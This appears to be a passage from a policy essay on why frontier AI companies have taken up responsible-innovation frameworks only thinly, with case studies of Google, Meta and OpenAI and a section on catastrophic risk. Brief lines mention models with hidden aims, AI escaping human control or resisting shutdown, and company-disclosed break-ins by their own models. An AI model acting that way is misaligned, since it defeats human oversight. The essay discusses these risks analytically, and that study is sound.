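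It is unusual for reviewers in a risk assessment to ask what people would lose without a product, and doing so is close to asking what the product is for. But the answer would usually count in favour of launching it, and Google's description doesn't tell reviewers to ask whether people could meet the same need in another way.

Two cases from 2022 show the reviews working fairly well. One team was using AI to map the world's land cover almost in real time. It consulted the reviewers, the World Resources Institute and BSR, a group that advises companies on sustainability, and then released the data and the model openly. Google's health ethics committee also decided in advance when the company might end its COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports. Its criterion, data quality, was narrow, but few companies decide how to stop a service while it is still running well.

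Google also trained its staff. More than 32,000 employees had taken courses on the AI Principles since late 2019, and more than 13,000 had completed an online set of puzzles and quizzes called the Responsible Innovation Challenge. Quizzes can test whether employees remember the principles, but Google's Moral Imagination workshop was closer to reflexivity, because product teams spent two days working through the ethical implications of products they might build. By then 248 people from 23 teams had attended, and Google says the workshop led to deeper consultations.

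Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. Most concerned putting generative models into products, and Digital Watch says the reviews covered Bard, Google's chatbot. These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. Google wrote in 2022 that it was learning from "thousands" of reviews since 2019, but the 2023 figures imply that there weren't many more than 250 in 2022. Google was probably counting different things.

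The 2023 update describes a difficult decision about whether to let users generate realistic images of people, which could help small businesses and creators make advertisements but could also produce deepfakes. Reviewers agreed to make the technology available with strict testing and filters. They seriously weighed benefits and harms, including social harms that many frontier safety frameworks leave out, but the process was ordinary risk management in form. Google was by then integrating the reviews into its company-wide risk management systems, which it said would help it comply with new rules such as the EU AI Act.

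### The uses Google ruled out

The 2018 principles went beyond risk management in one important respect. Besides seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Google allowed itself to proceed where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
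- Weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people.
- Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
- Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google's exclusion of harmful technologies was in effect a cost-benefit test. Its exclusions of weapons and of technologies that contravene human rights depended on purpose. Google would not build a product whose purpose was to injure people, however accurate or secure it might be. The EU's legislators later treated social scoring the same way, and Metzinger wanted a similar list of exclusions in the Commission's guidelines.

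Google's promise did not rule out military software for payroll, transport or translation, because injury is not the principal purpose of such software. Google decided which uses the promise covered, and it had warned that its list of excluded uses might change as it gained experience.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that this was a few weeks after the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration. Principles.design's *Google AI Principles* gives the three headings of the new principles as bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. According to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms"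 to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The old wording ruled out any project whose purpose violated those principles of law and human rights, whereas under the new wording staff manage projects so that they respect them.

Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had developed rapidly since 2018, which is a good reason to revise rules about testing but hardly explains a change of mind about weapons. The second, which does explain it, was their belief that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security, as quoted in The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons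 vanishes* (2025).

Many people would accept this argument about purpose. If democratic governments need AI to defend themselves, a company that refuses to help leaves the work to others. EPIC objects that the new language is vague enough to allow sensitive uses in weapons and surveillance. Some of Google's engineers might have been willing to build air defences but not to help track protesters. Those engineers cannot tell from the new principles where the company would stop, whereas the old list covered both subjects explicitly.

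### Where Google put its responsibility teams

Google has reorganised the people who do this work several times:

| Date | Who moved | New home | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The Responsible Innovation team | Office of Compliance and Integrity | More centralised governance |
| January 2024 | About 90% of that team | Trust and Safety, in the global affairs division | To put the work at the centre of trust and safety |
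| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind | To bring them closer to where the models are built |
| August 2026 | A responsibility unit of about 90 people in DeepMind | Global affairs | To bring responsibility teams closer together |

The 2022 move appears in Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). According to Digital Watch, Gennai left her post suddenly at the time of the January 2024 split, and employees were unsure how the reviews would continue. Google said the work would go on but gave few details.

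In April 2024, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the changes would make responsibilities clearer and strengthen the connection between models, products and users. He also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more red-teaming. These measures could improve on a review that most teams were able to skip. But they concern testing what a product does, and a standard launch test comes after the people in charge have decided to make the product.

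In August 2026, Google moved DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into global affairs, the division that runs lobbying and public policy. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal's report on the move by Erin Woo, who had seen the internal email announcing it. The team tests whether Google's models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the teams building Gemini, Google's main family of models, were doing. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Google replied that its responsibility teams would have more influence on the safety of what it builds if they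 worked more closely with one another.

Google's reply is partly right, since most of the old Responsible Innovation team had been in global affairs since 2024 and the transfer puts two groups with related work in one division. The complaint about independence also needs qualifying, because a unit inside DeepMind already worked for the people whose models it tested. But a lobbying division has its own interest in the results. A finding that a new model helps people make weapons would be awkward for a colleague telling legislators that the company's safeguards are sufficient.

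The complaint about access is stronger. Pichai made a similar point in 2024, when he moved responsibility staff into DeepMind so that they would be near the models. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that the transfer was part of a wider reorganisation in early September, and that some inside the company feared it would make risks and cybersecurity threats in new models harder to spot, though nobody outside Google can yet tell whether it has.

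### Miles Brundage and OpenAI

Brundage connected the scholarship with AI earlier than most people in the industry. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* appeared in 2016 in a collection on the philosophy of AI. Brundage (2019) took this work further in his dissertation at Arizona State University. Guston supervised it, and Erik Fisher, who had led the STIR laboratory studies, was on the committee.

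Brundage used RRI as a standard for judging the ways in which people were trying to govern AI, and concluded that existing efforts had several limitations. He thought the standard itself needed adapting, because AI is a general-purpose technology, which people can apply in almost any part of the economy. He singled out two difficulties:

- Publication norms matter a great deal. A laboratory that releases a general method or model can't foresee every use that other people will find for it, so the decision about what to publish may be its last real chance to influence them.
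- Laboratories need to coordinate. One that holds back a dangerous result achieves little if another publishes something similar a few months later.

In short case studies, he then asked experts for structured judgements about the future, worked through scenarios, and built formal models of how people might behave. He found that methods inspired by RRI had substantial potential for AI governance, though the case studies were small and he was testing an approach he favoured. He closed by listing further work that would strengthen RRI in AI.

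In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version in case people used it for spam or disinformation. It released larger and larger versions over nine months, looked for misuse between releases, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of it. Brundage co-wrote the company's report on the process. The staged release was a modest example of responsiveness, because OpenAI could have stopped at any stage if it had found serious misuse. It also showed why Brundage had worried about coordination, because in August two computer scientists from Brown University trained and released their own copy of the full-size model, three months before OpenAI released the original.

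Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and worked on its early programme of outside red-teaming. He later became its senior adviser for readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. His team advised OpenAI on how well the company and the rest of the world were preparing for such systems. This work comes closer to anticipatory governance than anything Meta's or Google's team did, because it treated society's ability to cope as part of the problem.

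Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. The company closed its AGI Readiness team, moving the economists under its chief economist and the other members to different teams. In a farewell essay, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He added that he did not think this would be controversial among OpenAI's leaders.

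His career shows that a frontier company could employ someone with this training for about six years and use his advice on how to release models and who should test them. He had less room to influence the company's purpose, because OpenAI had committed itself to building AGI in its charter in 2018, the year he joined.

### What the companies publish now

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta do not organise their main policies around the four dimensions. The most visible trace of those dimensions is the word "anticipate". In *Responsibility & Safety*, Google DeepMind says it works to anticipate and evaluate its systems against a broad range of AI-related risks. In its 2024 job advertisement *AGI Safety Manager*, the company places the role in a "Responsible Development & Innovation" team and asks the new manager to help anticipate the risks and challenges of AGI. In both cases anticipation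 means looking for hazards. Urueña would probably call this the predictive approach, since nobody asks the staff to imagine futures in which people pursued the same goals differently.

The companies do practise parts of the frameworks under other names. The table includes public documents and activities that resemble each dimension, along with statements of purpose and research on social and economic effects:

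| Element | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Tracks three kinds of severe harm | Writes threat models and thresholds before models reach them | Looks for a broad range of risks | Works back from catastrophic outcomes to the capabilities they would require |
| Reflexivity | Internal advisers check the evidence on safety | Must explain why benefits justify risks | Employs philosophers alongside technical staff | Had a team that questioned assumptions, until 2022 |
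| Inclusion | Surveyed over 1,000 people on model behaviour | Trained an experimental model on principles from the public | Uses outside experts for some human rights assessments | Has held three public forums on AI |
| Responsiveness | Paused some training in 2026 | Postponed a training run | An internal council evaluates projects | Promises to stop developing a model at the highest risk level |
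| Purpose | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Keeping developers who care about safety at the frontier | AI that benefits everyone and helps solve humanity's biggest challenges | A "personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| Social and economic effects | Estimates of how many jobs AI could affect | Regular reports on the work people do with Claude | Research on effects on work, the economy and politics | Asked forum participants where AI agents would be most valuable |

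Meta's entries on anticipation and responsiveness come from its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The entries on reflexivity are the weakest in the table. Most describe people checking whether a company's reasoning about safety is sound. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten also want an institution to examine its commitments, and a frontier company's main commitment is to build more capable models.

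DeepMind comes closest to the kind of integration Fisher proposed. According to Arab48's *مع احتدام السباق العالمي* (2026), an Arabic summary of a Guardian article, the political philosopher Iason Gabriel joined in 2017, when few laboratories had ethicists on their technical teams. He first studied bias and safety and now studies how AI could change the economy, politics and people's relationships. The Guardian also raised doubts about whether ethics teams can keep up with product development since ChatGPT. Unlike the STIR visitors, Gabriel has had years to influence his colleagues, but he works for the company whose plans he studies.

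All four companies state a purpose, and some of the statements reflect real choices. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with another careful project that shared its values, and to help it, if that project came close to building AGI first. This puts the goal above the company, although OpenAI would judge when the condition had been met. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to put superintelligence in the hands of individuals, and contrasted this with companies that would use it to automate all valuable work. People could usefully debate which of those futures they prefer.

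Google DeepMind's stated aim is harder to argue with, and so less informative. Owen Larter, who runs its frontier policy work, said in Hindustan Times' *AI governance is never a solved problem* that the mission was to develop advanced AI and put it into the world responsibly. He wants companies to study what a system can do, work with partners on its effects in use, and test ways of reducing the harm. He expects this work to continue indefinitely and does not want to separate present harms from extreme ones, which is close to what Tollon and Vallor recommend. But his account starts with the decision to develop advanced AI, while the 2013 questions also cover who will gain from that decision and what the alternatives are.

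The economic research could help outsiders with those questions. In 2023 researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks for about 80% of American workers. Since February 2025 Anthropic has published an Economic Index, which uses anonymised conversations to show what kinds of work people use Claude for. Guston and Sarewitz wanted social scientists to gather this kind of evidence while a technology was still developing. The companies have done so on a scale no university could match, because only they have the conversations.

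Frontier AI companies use this evidence mainly to describe what is happening to work. Under real-time technology assessment, the people who collected the evidence would also take it to the affected workers, then track whether the engineers changed what they were building. A union of call-centre staff, for example, could use Anthropic's figures to see which of its members' tasks people already give to Claude, but it would have no established way to submit a proposal about those tasks to the teams training the next model.

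## Why has uptake in frontier companies been thin?

Frontier AI companies look for hazards, survey the public and study how people use their models at work. None is known to have asked outsiders whether it should build the next model. Six explanations are common, and each would lead one to expect something different:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| No outsider can withhold the money | Companies do little unless a funder or regulator insists |
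| The mission has settled the purpose | Companies consult people on how a model behaves, but not on whether to build it |
| Competition and secrecy punish openness | Companies say least about unreleased work, and do less as rivals catch up |
| Ethics staff lack power | The work depends on individuals and lapses when managers move them |
| Hazards are easier to measure | Companies keep the parts that produce a number |
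| The frameworks are vague | Companies use them once somebody supplies good tools |

Much of the evidence comes from technology companies in general, and little of it from inside frontier laboratories.

### Who holds the money?

The EPSRC could hold back the SPICE balloon because it was paying for it, but investors pay for most frontier models. Blok and Lemmens (2015), in *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, point out that research on responsible innovation had mostly looked at academic laboratories, although most innovation happens in companies. They write that in companies the investor alone weighs the risk against the reward, and so makes the decision.

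*Responsible innovation in business* (Brand and Blok, 2019) explains why company law tends to give shareholders control. Shareholders are paid only after the company has met its contracts with everyone else, and many lawyers and economists think the people who bear this risk should be in charge. Directors and investors will usually approve a project only if they expect a return. They therefore have power over a frontier company similar to the EPSRC's over the research it funds, but they use it to judge whether projects will be profitable.

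Governments could ask companies what benefits a technology is meant to bring, but they usually ask this only when they fund the research. *Why Responsible Innovation* (von Schomberg, 2019) contrasts research funding, where officials promote particular technologies for declared ends, with product checks, where they leave the benefits to the market. A company that raises its own money deals mainly with the officials who check products.

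This explains why nobody outside Meta could stop it from closing its Responsible Innovation team, but not why Facebook founded the team when no funder required one. The British and European programmes showed that public funding doesn't reliably lead people to question a project's purpose either, because a funder with the power to stop a project may not want to ask why it exists.

Brand and Blok suggest that supporters of responsible innovation should also support giving a wider group of people a voice in running companies. In one of their examples, Lafarge, a multinational cement maker, set up panels of outsiders to advise its board on sustainability and biodiversity. Brand and Blok doubt that advice goes far enough. Anthropic has gone further in one respect, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some Risk Reports, but that approval concerns risk.

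### Does the mission settle the purpose?

People join OpenAI to build AGI, so a colleague who keeps asking why anyone should build it may seem to be questioning the company's purpose. If the mission has settled that question, we would expect companies to consult the public about how a chatbot behaves but not about whether to build it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have done.

But Facebook's Responsible Innovation team also started from products that people already wanted to build, and Meta closed it almost three years before Zuckerberg announced his plans for superintelligence. So a company can neglect questions of purpose without having a grand mission. The mission is also vaguer than it sounds.

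Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, tried to reopen the question within the profession. The 16 researchers, who include staff of Google and Hugging Face, presented their argument at a leading machine learning conference. They describe six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

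- People who use the same word assume that they share a goal. Definitions of AGI differ widely, and the differences often reflect conflicting values.
- Vague goals encourage bad science. If nobody has said what "general" means, no experiment can show that a system isn't general.
- Researchers treat the goal as purely technical, although any account of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having.
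- Money, luck or fashion can select a goal that has little merit. Researchers chase top scores on benchmarks, for instance, because high scores bring funding and fame.
- Researchers rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "generality debt", after the programmer's term for shortcuts that cost more to fix later.
- Most of the people whom AI will affect have no part in choosing the goal, and few researchers outside large companies can afford the computing power to pursue a different one.

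OpenAI shows how unsettled a company's purpose can be. Its charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that in 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, signed an agreement with a different definition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. If the reports are right, an investor helped write a version of the company's goal, which supports the financial explanation for thin uptake as much as the one about mission.

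The researchers want the field to name specific goals, pursue many at once, and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. The field could spread computing power across different kinds of AI research instead of devoting most of it to AGI. If people insist on a single goal, the researchers propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that better definitions of AGI would be enough. Morris and colleagues (2023), for example, proposed levels of AGI modelled on the standard levels of driving automation, which would let people attach particular risks to each level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such work might avoid some of the traps, but they argue that AGI attracts people because it offers one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that words such as "intelligence" will feed hype however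 carefully researchers define them.

A better reply from supporters of AGI is that a general system can serve a school, a hospital and a farm, so its developer doesn't have to choose among their purposes, and that benefiting human beings is at least as vague a goal as AGI. The argument about generality debt is a partial answer. Somebody still decides which tasks to train the system on, who gets access and whether to spend the money on it rather than on something else, even if nobody discusses these choices.

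The paper's argument about hype has held up less well, since by 2026 companies were pausing work because of what their models could do. Its argument about who chooses the goal does not depend on how capable the models are. But the paper is addressed to researchers, and the companies own most of the computers. Eight months after the paper first appeared, Altman announced the target date for OpenAI's automated researcher.

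### What competition explains

Companies often profit from knowing something their rivals don't, so Blok and Lemmens call the demand for transparent innovation "highly naive". They add that secrecy gives companies seeking investment or public support a reason to exaggerate what an unfinished product can do, which would mislead the outsiders they were supposed to deliberate with.

Brand and Blok give two examples of how openness and consultation can conflict with competition. An inventor must keep an idea secret until she has a patent, and she has to tell investors enough to interest them without letting them copy it. Consultation also takes time, during which competitors carry on. Brand and Blok conclude that companies have a reasonable excuse for refusing to accept, on their own, demands that would significantly reduce their capacity to innovate.

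Some evidence from industry supports this. An executive interviewed for *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) said that a company puts itself at a disadvantage by following rules that don't formally exist. The cuts to responsible AI teams during the race over generative AI fit this pattern, as does Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

Brand and Blok concede that nobody knows whether consultation slows innovation overall, because companies may learn from the people they consult. Frontier companies have disclosed things much more awkward than an account of their motives, such as break-ins by their own models. A rival would learn little from hearing why OpenAI wants an automated researcher. Secrecy can explain why companies keep outsiders away from early designs, but not why they say so little about what the systems are for.

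Rivalry explains more, partly because some executives treat it as the reason to build AI. Reis (2026), in *Design Concept*, observes that companies justify development by invoking a "technological race" or "democratic AI". Reis also notes that scholars of responsible innovation rarely discuss geopolitics. Google's leaders gave a similar reason when they dropped the ban on weapons. An engineer who believes that democracies must build powerful AI first already has an answer to "why are you doing this?", and a workshop on users' needs will not test that answer.

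Reis proposes an interactive story that might help technology workers reflect on power and technology. Workers would make choices in the story, and the program would assign each of them a character type to discuss with colleagues. Reis has designed the exercise but not yet tested it, and assumes that workers have little time to reflect and may face social consequences for doing so.

### The people who have to do the persuading

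Two interview studies give some support to the assumption about social cost. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people, most of whom were formally responsible for ethics at large companies with offices in California. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Many of the others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements.

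Most of those who spoke to Ali and colleagues said that their co-workers were friendly and willing to help. Their difficulties began when they wanted something changed. Suppose an ethics worker finds that a model works badly for some group of users:

1. She takes the problem to the product manager, who controls the time and money for new data and further tests.
2. The manager has a launch date, which senior executives have set, and often hears about the problem only after the engineers have trained the model.
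3. The engineers ask what score the model needs to reach. No law gives one, and the answer depends on what counts as fair.
4. The worker has no authority to delay the launch, so she looks for an influential member of the team who might take her side.
5. The company reorganises, her ally moves to another team, and she starts again.

Ali and colleagues call such people "ethics entrepreneurs", because they have to win support one colleague at a time. One intern had three bosses in three months. His job was to find evidence that ignoring harm on the platform would cost the company more money than slowing the platform down, and he never saw any that was strong enough. Another interviewee left his job because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. Several thought the risks were greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak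 up.

Several interviewees described a problem that a company could solve only by not using AI for the feature. Ethics workers are in a poor position to recommend that. One said she avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This probably got her into more meetings, but it also meant accepting that the product would be built.

Metcalf and colleagues trace part of the problem to beliefs that ethics workers share with their coworkers: the industry hires the most capable people, technology can solve social problems, and the market rewards the best solutions. People who believe their company has already hired the best minds have little reason to consult a panel of citizens.

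Companies can give formal power to people who raise awkward questions, and some have. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of every new product and committee approval for sensitive uses, and most of them liked the system. Other interviewees envied the formal checks that privacy and security had acquired, although those fields also still rely on enthusiasts. Some safety staff at frontier companies have gained formal authority too, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

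Commercial pressure may not fully explain the thin uptake either. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who build or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, some at companies and others in the police, research bodies or organisations that support survivors. They broadly shared a moral purpose, yet they acted on some ethical concerns and narrowed, postponed or dropped others. Do-Ngoc and Carmel attribute this to the habits of different professions. An investigator tends to look for evidence that will support a prosecution, while someone who works with survivors thinks first about their safety. The study is small and concerns a very different field, but it suggests that well-meaning engineers at an AI laboratory could overlook questions about purpose even without pressure to launch.

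### Hazards come with numbers and costs

An interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has warned investors that ethical problems with AI could hurt its revenue. Once managers see ethics this way, they can handle it like any other business risk, by estimating the legal, financial or reputational cost and deciding how much of it to accept. The question of whether the world needs a product doesn't fit this procedure, because companies don't get sued for failing to consider it.

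Metcalf and colleagues see a danger in this even for hazards. They cite Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which NASA's engineers and managers followed careful risk procedures and gradually came to regard warning signs as normal. Thezvi has a similar worry about companies that move their own thresholds.

Regulators mostly ask for the same things, as von Schomberg's contrast shows. Insurers probably do too, because they need a loss they can price. Auditors can check a documented procedure more easily than a motive, although Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said clients had failed to carry out some of their recommendations.

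But ease of measurement can't be the main reason. Anthropic's estimate of the risk from new biological weapons was very imprecise, and the company still built an elaborate procedure to deal with the threat. It can measure what people use Claude for far more accurately, but it has no comparable procedure requiring anyone to act on those figures.

Benefits can be measured too, as they are for medicines. Drug companies measure them because a regulator can keep a drug off the market until the company proves that it works, and von Schomberg notes that some authorities also consider whether a drug is worth its cost. This covers only part of what responsible innovation involves, since patients and doctors do not get to decide which diseases the company studies.

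### Would better tools have helped?

Noorman, Swierstra and Zandbergen (2017), in *Questioning the normative core of RI*, describe trying to introduce responsible innovation's methods of consultation to a start-up with social aims of its own. The start-up refused, for what they thought were "reasonable reasons". According to Brand and Blok, it was short of time and money, and its relations with the people it dealt with kept changing. It responded to their needs by making quick, provisional decisions. Noorman and colleagues concluded that scholars needed methods suited to that way of working.

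The EU project PRISMA had more success. Its researchers worked with eight companies in Britain, Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands, in fields such as synthetic biology and self-driving vehicles. In *Learning to do responsible innovation in industry*, van de Poel, Asveld and colleagues report that the researchers could motivate companies to take up RRI, but often only after changing their own assumptions and strategies. One barrier was that managers had no good way to show what RRI added to a product.

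The project then produced some of the missing tools. CORDIS, the European Commission's website on research results, lists a six-step method for drawing up a company plan, performance indicators, an agreement made through the European standards body CEN, and an online course. The eight companies had agreed to take part in a publicly funded project, so their experience shows that tools can help willing companies.

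The record of the frontier companies suggests that a shortage of tools was not the main problem. Facebook had its Foresight Workshops and Google its Moral Imagination workshops, but both companies still broke up the teams that ran them. Companies tolerate a good deal of vagueness in work their leaders care about. Safety was vague too, yet Anthropic has kept rewriting its thresholds instead of abandoning them.

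### Did companies take up the substance under other names?

A defender of the companies could argue that uptake is less thin than scholars think, because the companies already practise most of the four dimensions through threat models, surveys and postponed training runs. The start-up that refused Noorman and colleagues' methods still paid attention to people outside it. Outsiders might also underestimate such work because, according to Metcalf and colleagues, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

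This claim is right about much of anticipation and some of responsiveness. It's weaker on inclusion, because the companies chose the questions, and weakest on questions of what a technology is for. Facebook's decision not to let people filter potential dates by race is still one of the few known cases in which staff at a large AI company, here its Responsible Innovation team, questioned the purpose of a working feature.

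Some people in the companies would say that safety work is the responsible course. They think powerful AI is coming no matter who builds it, and that a careful company can do the most good by staying at the frontier, making its own models safe and pressing others to do the same. Anthropic uses this argument to explain why it won't pause alone.

The philosopher Joseph Heath's theory of business ethics, as Brand and Blok describe it, gives this view some support. Heath thinks companies and governments should divide moral responsibilities. Companies compete, which makes the economy efficient, but must not exploit market failures, for instance by imposing hidden costs on other people. Citizens and their governments decide what is just. A frontier company that reduces the danger its models pose to the public would be doing its share, and parliaments would be responsible for debating whether society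 wants AGI.

Heath's division depends on governments doing their part, and he also requires companies not to oppose regulation that corrects market failures. In the United States, federal legislation on frontier AI was still a proposal in early December 2026. If legislators don't hold the debate, the companies' own decisions replace it.

Other theorists of business argue that a company acting on public questions takes on a political role that needs democratic backing, though they do not want a public debate about every product. Brand and Blok ask whether human enhancement and a new type of solar panel should be treated alike. A plan to build AI that outperforms people at most paid work seems closer to enhancement. An executive could accept that and still refuse to wait for public consent because she expects a rival to go ahead anyway. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether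 AI would arrive at about the same speed if her company stopped.

### Separating the explanations

The Dutch food industry is a useful comparison because its companies aren't trying to build AGI or win an arms race. Researchers interviewed Dutch food firms that already wanted to innovate more responsibly, and some of the outside groups they dealt with. Even these firms were far from the two-way relationship with outsiders that scholars of responsible innovation have in mind. So uptake can be thin even without an ambitious mission. Both industries have competition, confidential plans and investor control, which may be enough to keep outsiders away from decisions.

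Rivals, secrecy and launch dates do not fully explain what happened inside the AI companies, because safety work faced them too. Safety staff got thresholds, sign-offs and sometimes a pause, while the responsible innovation teams disappeared. Both kinds of work also had problems with vagueness and results that could not be measured.

The remaining explanation is some mixture of the mission, the consequences of an accident and the beliefs of the people in charge, and the evidence does not separate these. A leader who wants AGI has good reason to fear a disaster, because it could end the project. A serious public discussion of whether to build AGI could end it too, but a company can choose not to invite that discussion, while accidents can happen regardless. The effect of private money is also hard to separate from that of the mission, because every frontier company has both.

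The reasons for thin uptake could be tested by a law requiring companies to explain publicly, before training a frontier model, what it was for and which alternatives they had considered. If some companies then changed their plans, this would suggest that uptake had been thin mainly because nobody had been entitled to demand these explanations. If they all published careful answers and trained the same models anyway, their mission would seem to be the greater obstacle.

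## Can the frameworks deal with catastrophic risk?

Leaders of frontier AI companies say they worry about disasters that could kill millions of people or end human control of the world. Scholars developed responsible innovation and anticipatory governance with nanotechnology, geoengineering and research grants in mind, and they usually assumed that people would survive their mistakes and learn from them. In April 2014, more than a year before OpenAI was founded, a researcher on existential risk called a doctoral student in Arizona to ask whether the field could help with dangers on this scale.

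### The conversation of 2014

The student was Miles Brundage, who joined OpenAI four years later, and the caller was Nick Beckstead of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. Beckstead asked beforehand whether frameworks for less extreme risks might carry over to global catastrophic ones, and whose work FHI could learn most from. He wrote up the answers in *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (Beckstead, 2014). He seems to have hoped that somebody had already solved part of his problem, but he recorded almost nothing of what he thought of the answers.

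Brundage thought that general frameworks for bringing social and ethical concerns into research might reduce catastrophic risks from AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, though they might not be enough in the longer term. He valued them for their good questions and some reasonable practices, which would need adapting to each technology. He also thought that science and technology studies could help FHI better judge which developments are inevitable and which can still be changed.

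Brundage openly acknowledged the differences between FHI and scholars of responsible innovation. FHI often looked 20 or more years ahead at particular technologies. Scholars of responsible innovation mostly looked at what laboratories were doing or would soon do, and wanted institutions that could cope with whatever came next. Technology assessors often concentrated on outcomes between the best and worst cases, while people worried about extinction study the worst case. Brundage knew of no framework for dangers that very small, unorganised groups might pose to everyone. Anthropic's threat model for biological weapons, which includes individuals and small groups, now fills part of that gap, and it came out of risk management.

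Brundage said that his field had little interest in existential risk. Social scientists tended to treat apocalyptic visions of AI as something to explain, and seldom as a danger to prepare for. He attributed this partly to ignorance of FHI's arguments and partly to a long history of failed forecasts. Some scholars still take a similar approach. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examine the unstated assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Such work is useful because a frightening forecast can rest on an undefended assumption, but explaining why people fear something does not show whether the fear is justified.

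### One careless developer

A company that practises responsible innovation improves only its own decisions, and one bad decision elsewhere may be enough to cause a disaster. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, calls this the unilateralist's curse. He is describing actions that a single organisation can take and that affect everyone, such as releasing a new organism. Even if all the organisations mean well and share the same values, some will misjudge the danger.

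Suppose that n companies could each build a dangerous system, and that each has a probability p of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20 companies each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is about 64%. If responsible innovation halved every company's chance of error, that figure would still be about 40%. If 19 companies stopped making the mistake and the last took no interest in responsible innovation, it would be 5%, which is much lower but still far too high for a system that might kill everyone. These figures are invented, and real companies do not decide independently because they read one another's papers, which can correct a mistake or spread it.

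Sandberg concludes that developers need to coordinate better, or at least pool what they know. Inclusion could help, because a company that explains its reasoning to outsiders is more likely to hear about evidence that worried somebody else. Reflection inside the laboratory matters too. Sundaram (2023), writing on existential risk and the governance of science, finds that many of the available measures involve scientists governing themselves in some way. None of this restrains a developer who refuses to take part. Rivalry adds to the problem, since a careful company that waits is still exposed to whatever a hastier one releases.

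Catastrophic risk also undermines Guston and Sarewitz's idea of steering science through small corrections. That approach suits a technology whose failures are local, but if the first serious failure is a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off, there may be no chance to correct it.

Another worry is that the public will misjudge a technical danger. Few citizens could tell whether a test for hidden aims in an AI model works. The volunteers in the 2008 American forum became better informed, but on questions that specialists could already answer. Specialists are divided on AI catastrophe, and Bareis and colleagues describe the idea that AI could escape human control as highly contested, so citizens have no settled expert view to defer to. They can still say how much risk they would accept in return for which benefits. A company's safety team has no special authority on that question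 of values, although the citizens' answer will depend on estimates that may be wrong by a large factor.

### The "AI 2027" test

In April 2025 a group of forecasters, including Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. Two days later Andrew Maynard, a scholar of risk and innovation at Arizona State University (ASU), put his name to a report on whether responsible innovation could cope with such a scenario.

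*Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from the ASU Future of Being Human initiative, was "Prepared by OpenAI o1/Deep Research", according to its title page. Deep Research is an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Maynard reviewed and edited the text. The title page repeats the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the report seems to contain some. The executive summary spreads the scenario over five years, about twice its original length, and some survey figures on companies' practices come from a LinkedIn post. OpenAI is also one of the companies under discussion. The report is best read as a survey of other people's arguments that one expert has checked, and its conclusions need support from elsewhere.

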